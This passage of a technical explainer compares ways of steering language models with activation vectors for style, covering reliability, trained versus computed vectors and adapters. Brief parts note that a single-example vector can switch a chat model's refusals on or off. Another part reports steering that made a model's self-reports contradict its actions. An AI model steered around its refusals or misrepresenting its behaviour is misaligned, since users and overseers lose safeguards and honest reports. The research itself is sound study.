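| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Here steering reached its maximum effect on simplicity at λ = 0.5. Raising λ to 1.5 made the summaries no simpler and lowered the fluency score by almost a third. Steering towards complex language could change the summaries more, because the unsteered ones were already simple, and λ = −1 achieved most of the possible change with little loss of fluency. Someone who looked only at the style scores would have no reason to stop at either value.

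Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. First the model invents facts that suit the target style, and later it repeats words associated with that style. Steering sentiment caused more inventions than steering readability, as one would expect if sentiment is partly a matter of content. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair for flying through Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment at λ = 1.5, a small Llama model wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers. The sentence is fluent and has the right tone, so neither a sentiment classifier nor a fluency check would catch the error.

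Steering alone usually had no effect on toxicity until λ passed 2, and by then the summaries were breaking down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Other styles that a model has learned to avoid could be equally hard to produce, although the study didn't test any.

The researchers also compared steering with instructions added to the prompt. These are the results for news articles with the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters). Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and the reading level is an estimated US school grade.

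| Method | Sentiment | Reading level |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, λ = −2 | −0.55 | 14.3 |
| Steering, λ = −1 | −0.30 | 13.7 |
| Prompt for negative or complex text | −0.30 | 15.2 |
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 12.6 |
| Prompt for positive or simple text | 0.27 | 10.4 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.20 | 10.2 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.79 | 11.1 |

At moderate strength, steering and prompting were about equally effective, though prompting was better at making the language complex. Steering had a much stronger effect than prompting only at high strength, and only for sentiment. In larger models the two methods performed about equally well, because prompting gained more from model size than steering did. Prompting had almost no effect on text quality, but larger models tolerated strong steering better than smaller ones.

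Combining prompting with steering gave the best results. In Gemma 3 12B, a matching prompt with λ = 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone did at λ = 1.5. At the same high λ, the combination does more damage than steering alone, so its advantage depends on using the prompt to keep λ low. Presumably the model produces part of the shift by following the prompt as it would any instruction, so less steering is needed.

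Another remedy is to steer only where it seems necessary. At each token, the program measures where the current activation lies on the line between the two averages (the κ scale used for choosing a layer). If the activation is already beyond the average of the target texts, the program doesn't add the vector. In Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the damage but weakened the control.

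### When steering goes the wrong way

Average scores can hide failures on individual inputs. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues steered two chat models on multiple-choice questions about dozens of behaviours. According to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the effect varied widely between questions, and the vector made the wanted answer less likely for a considerable share of them.

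This was partly because the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty seems to come mostly from the behaviour or its dataset. The vectors became less effective when Tan and colleagues added other instructions to the prompt. They carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is when users need them least.

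Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured these reversals for 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They took the logit of the wanted answer, which is the model's score for that token before conversion to a probability, minus the logit of the other answer:

m(x) = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

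For each question x, the effect of steering is the change in m. If m rises from −2 to −1, the probability of the wanted answer, counting only the two options, rises from 12% to 27%. The other answer is still more likely, but the vector has had the intended effect. If m falls, the question counts as "anti-steerable".

About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. The share ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another, and 50% is what we would expect if the vector pushed in a random direction on each question.

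Adding the same vector can have opposite effects on different questions. If the later layers were linear, the change in m would depend only on λ and the vector, so it would be the same for every question. Reversals are therefore direct evidence that the later layers respond to the vector differently in different contexts. Increasing λ may not fix the reversals, since it may also push the anti-steerable questions further in the wrong direction.

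It is less clear how often this happens with styles. In Leino and Karlgren's comparison, the unsteered answer was closer to the intended style in only 1% of the English pairs and 1% to 5% of the Finnish pairs. The two measures differ, because a judge comparing whole answers will overlook small shifts that show up in a logit, and because Leino and Karlgren had chosen strengths that worked. Still, a marked style in free text seems much less likely to reverse than an average multiple-choice behaviour.

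### Predicting success from the activations

Two properties of the recorded activations help predict which behaviours will steer well. The first is how closely the differences from individual pairs agree, measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. Higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

In the worked example with joy and anger, the differences (2, 0, −2) and (4, −2, 2) have cosine similarities of 0.67 and 0.90 with their mean, (3, −1, 0), so the agreement is 0.79. Real differences agree far less. For a behaviour whose vector needs about 150 pairs to stabilise (r = 23 in the earlier formula), the average similarity would be only about 1/√24, or 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees between a typical difference and the mean.

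This measure is partly arbitrary for style collections with unmatched texts, because there is no correct way to pair the texts. Swapping the partners in the example changes the differences to (2, −2, 0) and (4, 0, 0) and the agreement to 0.92, although the steering vector stays the same.

The second predictor is how well separated the two groups are, measured by d′, the index used earlier to rank layers. Computing d′ requires only labels. The groups overlapped heavily for the behaviours for which steering worked worst, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found significant correlations between d′ and all three of its measures of success.

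A user who computes d′ for a new style should do so on texts that did not go into the vector. Otherwise chance alone can produce separation. Suppose there is no real difference between two styles, and the activations vary equally in D independent directions. With n texts per style, the averages will still differ by chance, and every text has helped to pull its own average to one side. The index for those same texts comes out at about

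d′ ≈ √(2D/n)

With 200 texts per style and 100 directions, this gives d′ = 1 for a vector that represents nothing, and with all 4,096 directions it would give 6.4. On texts that weren't used to compute the vector, d′ would be close to zero.

Neither predictor shows what to do about a poor score, which could mean that the model has no single direction for the behaviour or that the examples failed to bring it out. Braun and colleagues also tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions. Diallo and colleagues report neither agreement nor separation, although it would be easy to check whether either explains why disgust steers well and surprise doesn't.

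### Several vectors at once

Adding vectors for two styles, such as joy and Shakespearean English, is less reliable than adding either one alone. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots tried to steer several behaviours at once, including short-sightedness and the pursuit of wealth. Merging the vectors into one largely failed, but adding them separately at different places in the model was more promising. Diallo and colleagues say the study found significant interference and that the results depended strongly on the choice of layer.

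Some interference would occur even in a perfectly linear model. Let β₁ be the weights with which the model reads joy, v₁ the joy vector and v₂ the Shakespeare vector. Adding both changes the joy score by

λ₁(β₁·v₁) + λ₂(β₁·v₂)

The second term is the Shakespeare vector's side effect on joy. Suppose each vector raises its own score by 1, the Shakespeare vector lowers the joy score by 0.5, and the joy vector raises the Shakespeare score by 0.2. At λ = 1 for both, the joy score rises by only 0.5, while the Shakespeare score rises by 1.2. Because the side effects are known here, the user can correct for them. Strengths of about 1.36 for joy and 0.73 for Shakespeare raise both scores by 1.

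Side effects can be one-way. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. Most of the other single vectors had little effect on properties they weren't meant to change, at least until steering badly degraded the text. This is encouraging for combining vectors, although the study did not test any combinations.

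Combining vectors creates two further problems that are harder to correct. First, each extra vector moves the activation further from its normal range. The sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is 1.4 times as long as either one, and the sum of five is 2.2 times as long. If quality depends on the total shift, the user has to weaken every style to add another. Second, because the later layers are non-linear, side effects measured for one vector alone may change when a second is added.

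### What a model reports and what it does

Some of the evaluations so far score the text that a steered model writes. In others, including most of the multiple-choice tests, the model answers questions about itself, such as whether it would make a certain statement. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one vector changes both.

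One study computed vectors for risk-taking in nine ways and applied them to four open-weight models. Each model filled in two questionnaires about its attitude to risk and performed two risk-taking tasks. The questionnaires and tasks were in separate conversations so that answers in one couldn't influence the other. The vector had the same strength in both. An effect counted only if it was larger than the effect of random vectors.

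A vector's effect depended largely on its source. Vectors from descriptions of character, such as that of a risk-taker, changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the behaviour in none. Vectors recorded while the model made its own choices in the tasks changed the behaviour in all 16 tests, often by a very large amount, but had no detectable effect on the questionnaire answers. Only vectors from direct instructions for the task changed both, though weakly. Much of their effect on behaviour came from wording. When the researchers removed twelve directions associated with particular words, mostly words for quantities, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of that effect, while vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

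The vectors for self-report and behaviour were almost at right angles, and here adding one of each worked well. When both pointed towards more risk, or both towards less, the model's questionnaire answers and behaviour shifted together in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report vector made the model report one attitude and act on the opposite one in 77% of cases. This happened less often when the behaviour vector also affected the questionnaire answers, as expected from the side effects described above.

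The experiment tested risk-taking, which is not a style, and nobody seems to have repeated it with formality or an author's manner. But the same gap could easily arise there. For example, a vector computed from the multiple-choice question about using more slang might make the model more willing to agree to use slang while its prose stays as formal as before. Texts written in the style are closer to the recordings of the model's own choices, since they show the behaviour instead of describing it. That favours computing a style vector from such texts and testing it on what the model writes about other topics.

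## What changes if the vector is trained instead of computed?

Every steering method has a form, such as adding one constant vector at every token, and a way of finding the numbers it uses, such as averaging activations or training with gradients. Hewitt treats these as separate choices in *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026), although people often conflate them. A trained vector has the same form as a computed one and differs only in how its numbers are found.

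Using a trained vector therefore takes the same amount of compute as using a computed one. The two also have the same limits, because both are constant vectors. For example, no constant vector can move each day of the week to the next one, however long it is trained. But if a computed vector works poorly because it came from badly matched texts, a better constant vector may exist.

The distinction also resolves an apparent conflict in the evidence. Im and Li found that the mean difference steered better than a principal component or a classifier's weights, while Hewitt concludes that trained vectors steer better, keep the text's quality and have fewer side effects. Both can be right because Im and Li compared only vectors estimated from recorded activations. Even their classifier was trained to predict labels, not to change what the model writes.

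### One vector for each sentence

Subramani and colleagues trained a separate vector for every sentence. For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, they looked for the vector

ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

where p is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the next token when the program adds z. The entries start out random, and gradient training then adjusts them. To test the result, the researchers gave the model only z and a marker for the start of a text, and had it pick the most probable token each time.

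In the smallest GPT-2, adding a trained vector of 768 numbers at layer 6 or 7 of 12 was enough to make the model reproduce whole sentences almost perfectly, including some longer than 40 words. Adding vectors to the embeddings or just before the final matrix did not have this effect.

Such a vector holds the subject and wording of its sentence as well as the style. To isolate sentiment, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 sentences for each sentiment and subtracted:

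v = z̄(target) − z̄(source)

ẑ(new) = z(sentence) + λv

This style vector is also a difference of means, and differs only in averaging trained vectors instead of activations. Although nobody trained it to alter sentiment, it worked about as well as some models built for that task, and it remained competitive with only 10 sentences per sentiment.

The effect of λ was uneven. With the vector for "the taste is excellent!", the output didn't change for λ up to 1. At 1.5 the model got stuck on the word "bitter", and at 2 it wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

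### The comparison on Alpaca-7B

Konen and colleagues used the same procedure for their trained vectors, except that they subtracted the average for all other styles. They allowed up to 400 rounds of adjustment (epochs) per sentence.

| | Yelp | GoEmotions | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train the vectors | 150 hours | about 100 hours | 150 hours |
| Usable trained vectors per layer | 470 | 89 | 491 |
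| Time to record activations | at most 8 hours | at most 8 hours | at most 8 hours |
| Texts available for computed vectors | 542,000 | about 5,000 | 36,790 |

For Yelp, training took 19 minutes per usable sentence, while recording took about 0.05 seconds per review. Most of this gap comes from the number of passes through the model. Recording takes one pass, while training takes 2,400 per sentence, because it makes 400 adjustments at each of three layers and each adjustment needs a forward and a backward pass. The training time also includes failed attempts, since Konen and colleagues discarded vectors whose loss stayed at 5 or above.

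To keep even this feasible, they trained only at layers 18 to 20 and only on sentences of up to 50 characters, about the length of the review "the food was great and the staff were friendly."

The computed vectors had the stronger effect on sentiment. On emotion, the trained vectors raised the classifier's scores for every target except disgust and surprise, but these scores were misleading because, from λ = 0.75 upward, the answers were mostly repeated keywords, such as "sadly" for sadness.

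Konen and colleagues also computed vectors from only the 89 comments for which they had trained vectors. The text stayed more stable, but on subjective prompts the steering mostly failed, and the answers leaned towards joy whatever the target emotion. This is unsurprising, since 89 comments across six emotions leave only about 15 for each average.

When both methods used the same data, neither controlled emotion well. The computed vectors did better in the main experiment at least partly because they could draw on 5,000 comments. That is a practical advantage, but Konen and colleagues also claim that computed vectors perform better, not just that they are more efficient. Their test on equal data doesn't support the performance claim for emotion.

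The training in this comparison was also unusually wasteful. The program took hours to find vectors that reproduce individual reviews word for word, and then averaged away most of that detail. A user who wants a style vector can instead train a single vector on the whole collection.

### What training can see

The simplest way to do this is the language-modelling objective. Given instructions x and responses y in the target style, the program looks for the one vector that makes all the responses as probable as possible:

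v = argmax_v Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, v)

The sum runs over every token of every response. Because the same vector is used for all the responses, it can't store each one and has to capture something they share.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives that the gradient for the steering vector v is λg, where λ is the factor that scales v and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation at the steered layer. Computing g requires working backwards through all the later layers, so each adjustment to v takes account of what those layers do with it, whereas a difference of means is computed without them.

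The contrast is clearest if the program adds v after the last layer, just before the matrix that produces the token scores. Leaving normalisation aside, the score of token t is wₜ·(a + v), where wₜ is that token's row in the matrix. The derivative of the log probability of the correct token y is

w_y − Σₜ pₜwₜ

At the best v, these derivatives add up to zero over the whole collection, so the average of w_y over the tokens in the texts equals the average of Σₜ pₜwₜ over the steered model's predictions. Training therefore makes the model's average prediction match the target texts, while a difference of means makes the average activation match them without fitting the predictions directly. When the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, there is no such simple condition, but training still optimizes the predictions.

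Suppose formal and informal texts differ equally in two entries of the activation, so Δ = (1, 1). Later layers use the first entry to choose formal words, but a constant shift in the second makes the model repeat itself. The computed vector includes both differences. Training lowers the vector's second entry, because a model that repeats itself assigns lower probability to the example texts.

Under the language-modelling objective, anything that makes the examples more probable enters the vector, and there is no contrast set to cancel what both styles share. A vector trained on Yelp praise with no instruction before it could pick up food in general, whereas the computed vector should pick up only the food talk that goes with praise. Placing a suitable instruction before each example helps, because a request for a restaurant review already makes words about food more probable.

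### Training on pairs of answers

Wu and colleagues reintroduce the contrast with an objective called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that contains the target concept. The program adds the vector w in one run of the model, giving probabilities p₊, and removes w's direction from each activation h in another, giving p₋. When h·w is positive, removal means subtracting (h·w/|w|²)w. For example, if w = (2, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

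Adding the vector should favour the concept answer, and removing its direction should favour the ordinary one:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p₊(yᶜ | x) − (1/|y|) log p₊(y | x)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p₋(y | x) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p₋(yᶜ | x)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the loss falls as Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ rise. The weight β⁺ is the ordinary answer's log probability in the unsteered model minus the other answer's, with a minimum of 1. β⁻ reverses the subtraction and has the same minimum. It is usually 1, because the unsteered model normally assigns the ordinary answer a higher probability.

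If the log probability is −60 for the ordinary answer and −160 for the concept answer, β⁺ is 100. Δ⁺ then weights the concept answer 100 times as heavily as the ordinary one, so this half of the loss is close to the language-modelling objective. That may be why Wu and colleagues found that the two objectives give vectors with high cosine similarity.

They also vary the strength at random during training, from 2 to 20 for the Gemma 2 models. Without this, the results depended much more on the training settings.

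The evaluation uses AxBench, a steering benchmark from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table shows results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, each steered at two different layers.

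| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Trained, language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Trained, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The trained vectors score two to four times as high as the computed ones. The choice between the two training objectives affects the score far less, and hardly at all on the larger Gemma 3 models (1.219 against 1.230 with 12 billion parameters, and 1.228 against 1.269 with 27 billion). Training doesn't guarantee a good vector, since an earlier preference objective, BiPO, did about as badly as the difference of means on Gemma 2.

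### How far to trust the gap

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Wu and colleagues tuned their own vectors carefully but took the difference-of-means scores from the earlier AxBench study. But AxBench also tested ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction, and it scored 0.401 to 0.633, two to three times as high as the difference of means. Better tuning therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

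The averages may also have been noisy. For each concept, the benchmark has 72 answers with the concept and 72 without it, and the two groups answer different instructions. Matched pairs or a few hundred more texts might have given better vectors. Noise can't be the whole explanation, however, because the difference of means was among the best methods in the AxBench study at *detecting* the same concepts. The vectors had evidently captured the concepts, but adding them to the activations didn't get the concepts into the text very well. Training on the output can correct this kind of failure.

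It is less clear whether the gap carries over to style, since most of the benchmark's concepts are topics. In one training example, the prompt is a request for minor noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the concept is gambling, and the target answer compares one house to a slot machine. A vector has to steer strongly to get such words into an unrelated answer, whereas an answer can be formal or cheerful and still keep to the subject. Leino and Karlgren's computed vectors for conversational and jolly English already won nearly all their comparisons, so training has less room to improve on them. But those comparisons would not reveal a modest loss of quality, which training might prevent.

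In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing style, Wu and colleagues trained vectors on 20 writing rules, then applied them with negative strength to stop the model from following those rules. In Gemma 3 12B, this worked well for emoji, exclamation marks and answering in a particular language, but less well for the past tense and the passive voice. They suggest that training is more effective when the examples differ more from the model's usual answers. If so, a subtle writing style would be harder to train than an exaggerated one.

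### What training costs now

Training one vector with RePS takes 5 to 8 minutes. At the 10¹⁴ operations per second estimated earlier, recording activations for 144 texts of 128 tokens on a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3 seconds. Training is therefore about 100 times slower, but few users would mind waiting 8 minutes, which is far less than Konen and colleagues' 150 hours.

Finding good settings takes longer for a trained vector. Training requires a learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and dropout rate (the share of values that the program randomly sets to zero during training), none of which a computed vector needs. Wu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for each method and objective on the Gemma 2 models, and about 1,000 in the whole study. At 5 to 8 minutes each, 72 runs take 6 to 10 hours for a single concept. The team tuned on only three concepts and reused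 the settings for all the others. A user who wants many style vectors can do the same, but someone who wants only one may spend most of the time searching for settings.

Both methods still require choosing a layer and a strength. In Gemma 3, the trained vectors' scores differed drastically between layers.

### Fitting the examples too closely

Training can produce a vector that makes GPT-2 recite a sentence, so it can also overfit its training data. With a handful of examples, training may find a vector that makes those answers probable without changing the style of others. Averaging leaves much less room for this because it can't adjust the vector's entries to suit the output. Hewitt's trained vector, which steers towards four different tasks at four strengths, shows how flexible training is.

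A vector trained on very few examples can sometimes generalize. According to the forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a vector trained on one example can change whether a model refuses requests across many other inputs. Chat models have already learned to turn refusal on or off, so one example may be enough to find a vector that controls it. An author's style has no obvious equivalent, so training on a single page of Hemingway could produce a vector for the page's subject, such as fishing, instead of his style.

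The choice of training prompts matters as well as the number of examples. For mathematical concepts, AxBench takes training instructions from collections of mathematics problems but tests the vectors on general questions. Steering scores differed considerably between concepts from text, code and mathematics, and Wu and colleagues suspect this mismatch is the cause. For Gemma 3 they rebuilt the training data with general instructions. The suspected effect is a reason to train a style vector on responses to the kinds of prompt the model will later receive, and to test it on prompts not used in training.

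The examples also limit what the vector can learn. GPT-4o-mini wrote the benchmark's concept answers, so a vector trained on them learns each concept as that model portrays it. Computed vectors have the same problem when they come from synthetic texts, but training rewards reproducing the examples' exact words, so a trained vector may pick up more of the writer's habits.

Successful steering is also weak evidence of what a vector represents, because very different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour alone can't identify a unique vector. The conference version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that changing a vector at right angles to its original direction preserved 95% to 100% of its effect. Training finds one of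 the vectors that work, so a low cosine similarity between a trained and a computed vector isn't evidence that either is wrong.

### Using the later layers without training

A steering vector can account for the later layers without being trained. The single-neuron vectors that Shone and Dunlap tested may have matched trained methods because the model's original training had already shaped each neuron's output for its effect on later layers, which is not true of an average of recorded activations.

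*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand) directly measures how a change at one layer affects a later layer. A small change δ at the earlier layer changes the later one by approximately Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The paper's method, Power Steering, looks for the δ of length 1 that makes Jδ longest. It starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by JᵀJ, which stretches the most influential direction more than the others. For example, if J = diag(3, 1), the vector (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), which points almost entirely along the first axis. This takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, because the method never computes the full matrix.

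On seven tests of AI-risk behaviours with Qwen3-14B, Power Steering performed about as well as MELBO, which uses more compute to train vectors that have a large effect on a later layer. Both methods find directions that strongly influence the model, but neither uses labels, so the user still has to check whether any of those directions corresponds to a style.

### Turning a vector into a prompt

Another approach is to start from a computed vector and search for an input with the same effect. Despite its title, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis by Akar (2026), mostly does this. Its vector for answering in German is the difference between the model's mean activations on German and English versions of the same questions and answers. The program records the activations that the vector produces at a few positions after the prompt, then searches for extra text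 that makes the unsteered model's activations match them.

For German, the text found by the search reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and also worked well on other prompts and other models. The search needs access to a model's internals, but using the text doesn't, so a steering effect can in principle be transferred to a model that accepts only text. This has little practical benefit for German, since "Answer in German" is easier to write. The method would be more useful for a style that a user can illustrate with examples but can't describe, but neither of Akar's two test behaviours is of this kind.

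## How do computed vectors compare with fine-tuning and adapters?

A trained vector has the same form as a computed one. Fine-tuning and adapters have a different form, which lets their effect vary with the input. They usually control the output more strongly than a computed vector, but in the most detailed study of authorial style, LoRA's stronger control came with much worse text. With only a few training examples, a vector whose strength varies with the input can do as well as an adapter.

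### What each can express

A steering vector turns an activation x into x + λv, so it adds the same thing whatever x is. LoRA adds BAx to the output of a weight matrix. If a₁ to aᵣ are the rows of A and b₁ to bᵣ are the columns of B, then

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

A rank-r LoRA adds r fixed directions, and the input determines how much of each. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. For an input x, it adds (a · x)b. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (2, −1), LoRA adds (6, −3) for the input (3, 5) and nothing for the input (0, 5). A constant steering vector b would add (2, −1) for both inputs.

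Because an adapter's change can depend on the activation x, an adapter could move each day of the week to the next one, which no constant vector can do. If the days lie on a circle, this move is a rotation R, which is equivalent to adding (R − I)x. R − I has rank 2, so a rank-2 adapter could learn it in principle.

LoRA can't reproduce every constant vector exactly, because its update, BAx, is zero when x is zero and changes sign when x does. It can come close if the inputs share a large component, since a·x, where a is a row of A, is then nearly the same for all of them.

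Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare what fine-tuning and steering can each do to one layer. By "steering" they mostly mean a small trained adapter that changes an activation by an amount that depends on it, which is more flexible than adding a constant vector. They simplify the layer to

g(x) = x + W F(x)

where F(x) stands for the values inside the feedforward block and W is the block's output matrix. Fine-tuning W changes the contribution of F(x) but leaves x as it is. Steering after the layer acts on the whole sum, so it changes x and F(x) together. Only a combination of the two can change them separately.

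In the simplest case, x is a single number instead of a vector, W = 1, and F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The table shows the slope of the output on either side of zero. The Greek letters are trainable parameters.

| Change to the layer | Output | Slope for x < 0 | Slope for x > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + F(x) | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning W | x + αF(x) | 1 | 1 + α |
| Input-dependent steering | β(x + F(x)) | β | 2β |
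| Both | γ₁x + γ₂F(x) | γ₁ | γ₁ + γ₂ |
| Constant vector | x + F(x) + v | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the layer should output the absolute value of x, which has a slope of −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Neither fine-tuning nor steering can do this alone, because fine-tuning can't change the slope for negative x and steering can't change the ratio between the two slopes. Combining them produces the right output, with γ₁ = −1 and γ₂ = 2. Adding a constant vector changes neither slope, but it is the only change in the table that affects the output at x = 0.

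A real model is less restricted than this. Fine-tuning can also change F, and steering can partly treat x and F(x) separately if they point in different directions. The later layers also make the effect on the text vary, even when the steering vector is constant.

Adila and colleagues also trained their adapters on six tasks, including yes-or-no questions, arithmetic and long lists of operations, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. At rank 8, the adapters came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. A version that trained only one constant vector per layer scored 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Constant vectors therefore lose relatively little performance on these tasks when they are trained. The experiments didn't include computed vectors.

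Training LoRA and steering together at first gave almost no benefit, because both learned the same directions. The researchers then forced the two to work in directions at right angles. They report gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone, but the largest gain was over a rank-8 LoRA, which has far fewer parameters than the combination. A rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combination, did about as well. The combination beat it in five of nine tests, never by more than 0.6 points, and lost one by 5 points. Combining the methods extends what a layer can compute, but these results show little practical benefit.

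### Imitating an author from three abstracts

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for style. Qwen3-4B had to write the abstract of a scientific paper in the style of its first author. It received an outline of the paper, and every method except the baseline also used three other abstracts by the same author. All the papers date from 2022 or earlier, so that no modern language model could have written the abstracts.

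The researchers tested five ways of using the three abstracts:

- **Prompt:** the abstracts go into the prompt, with an instruction to imitate their style.
- **Computed vectors:** the model writes its own neutral abstract for each of the three papers. The program averages the activations over each abstract's tokens, subtracts the neutral abstract's from the author's, and averages the three differences. It adds the result at layers 18 to 20 with λ = 0.875.
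- **Predicted vectors:** a small network turns the three abstracts into a steering vector for each of the 36 layers. Gradient training on other abstracts has taught it to do this, so a new author needs no further training.
- **Predicted LoRA weights:** a similar network produces a rank-8 LoRA for layers 18 to 20.
- **Shared LoRA:** training produces one rank-8 LoRA for all authors, and the three abstracts go into the prompt.

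Computing the vectors requires slightly more information than the other methods do, because the model needs outlines of the three earlier papers to write its neutral versions.

A classifier measured style by comparing each generated abstract with abstracts by known authors and predicting which author it matched. A language model measured quality by choosing between the generated abstract and the author's real one, judging each pair in both orders. The preference rate is the share of these comparisons that the generated abstract won. "Seen" authors had other abstracts in the training data, while "unseen" authors had none. All figures are percentages.

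| Method | Style accuracy, 203 seen authors | Preference rate, seen | Style accuracy, 328 unseen authors | Preference rate, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0 | 97.9 | 22.9 | 97.4 |
| Prompt | 28.1 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 90.2 |
| Computed vectors | 34.5 | 94.3 | 26.2 | 95.1 |
| Predicted vectors | 35.0 | 89.6 | 28.4 | 87.5 |
| Predicted LoRA weights | 36.5 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
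| Shared LoRA | 49.8 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| The author's real abstract | 53.2 | – | 41.5 | – |

A model with no information about the author still reaches 31.0% style accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing, because researchers tend to keep writing about the same topics and the classifier can often identify an author from the subject alone. When the shared LoRA generated text about a different author's paper in the target author's style, style accuracy fell to 0.3%. Either the classifier can't recognise a style on an unfamiliar topic, or the LoRA can't reproduce a style on an unfamiliar topic.

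The useful range for seen authors therefore runs from 31.0% to 53.2%, the score for real abstracts. Computed vectors cover 16% of that range, predicted LoRA weights 25% and the shared LoRA 85%. The computed vectors led to only 7 more correct attributions among the 203 abstracts for seen authors, and 11 more among the 328 for unseen authors. Gains this small could be partly chance, although it's reassuring that both sets show one.

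The judge preferred the plain model's abstracts to human ones 97.9% of the time, but the shared LoRA's only 38.1% of the time. Popp and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour machine-written text, so much of the fall could come from sounding more human. Even a perfect imitation of the author would score only about 50%, because the judge couldn't tell it from the real abstract. The rest of the fall is probably a real loss of quality, since the researchers also found frequent repetition when they read the abstracts.

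Predicted LoRA weights beat computed vectors on both measures for unseen authors, but computed vectors had the higher preference rate for seen authors. For both groups, putting the three abstracts in the prompt gave worse results on both measures than leaving them out. Popp and colleagues suggest that the instruction to imitate makes the model write in a more generic register.

The study doesn't train a separate LoRA adapter for each author, which is the most common use of LoRA, because about five abstracts per author was too little data. The shared LoRA also had the example texts in its prompt and could copy phrases from them, while the predicted LoRA weights came only from a numerical summary of the texts.

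### Are the vectors specific to an author?

The computed and predicted vectors differed in style accuracy by only one abstract for seen authors. Yet they were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity between −0.03 and −0.05 at layers 18 to 20. The computed vectors also concentrated their length in a few entries, while the predicted ones spread it evenly.

This could be another case of different directions having the same effect. Alternatively, neither vector may capture much about the individual author. The computed vectors are made by contrasting human abstracts with text written by the model, so they contain whatever separates the two. Shifting the output towards human writing in general could raise style accuracy, because the classifier compares the output with human-written abstracts.

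A simple control would be to steer with another author's vector. If that worked just as well, the vectors would not be specific to their authors. Popp and colleagues list the lack of this control as a limitation of their predicted vectors and LoRA weights, and the same doubt applies to the computed vectors. They also did not check whether vectors from different abstracts by the same author are more alike than vectors from different authors. They did not try subtracting the average vector of all authors from each one, which would remove the shared part.

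Three abstracts are also very few to average. For a behaviour with r = 23 in the earlier noise formula, a vector computed from three pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.34 with the vector computed from unlimited pairs. Whole abstracts with matched content are probably less noisy than multiple-choice questions, but a user with thirty texts by an author could still expect a considerably better vector.

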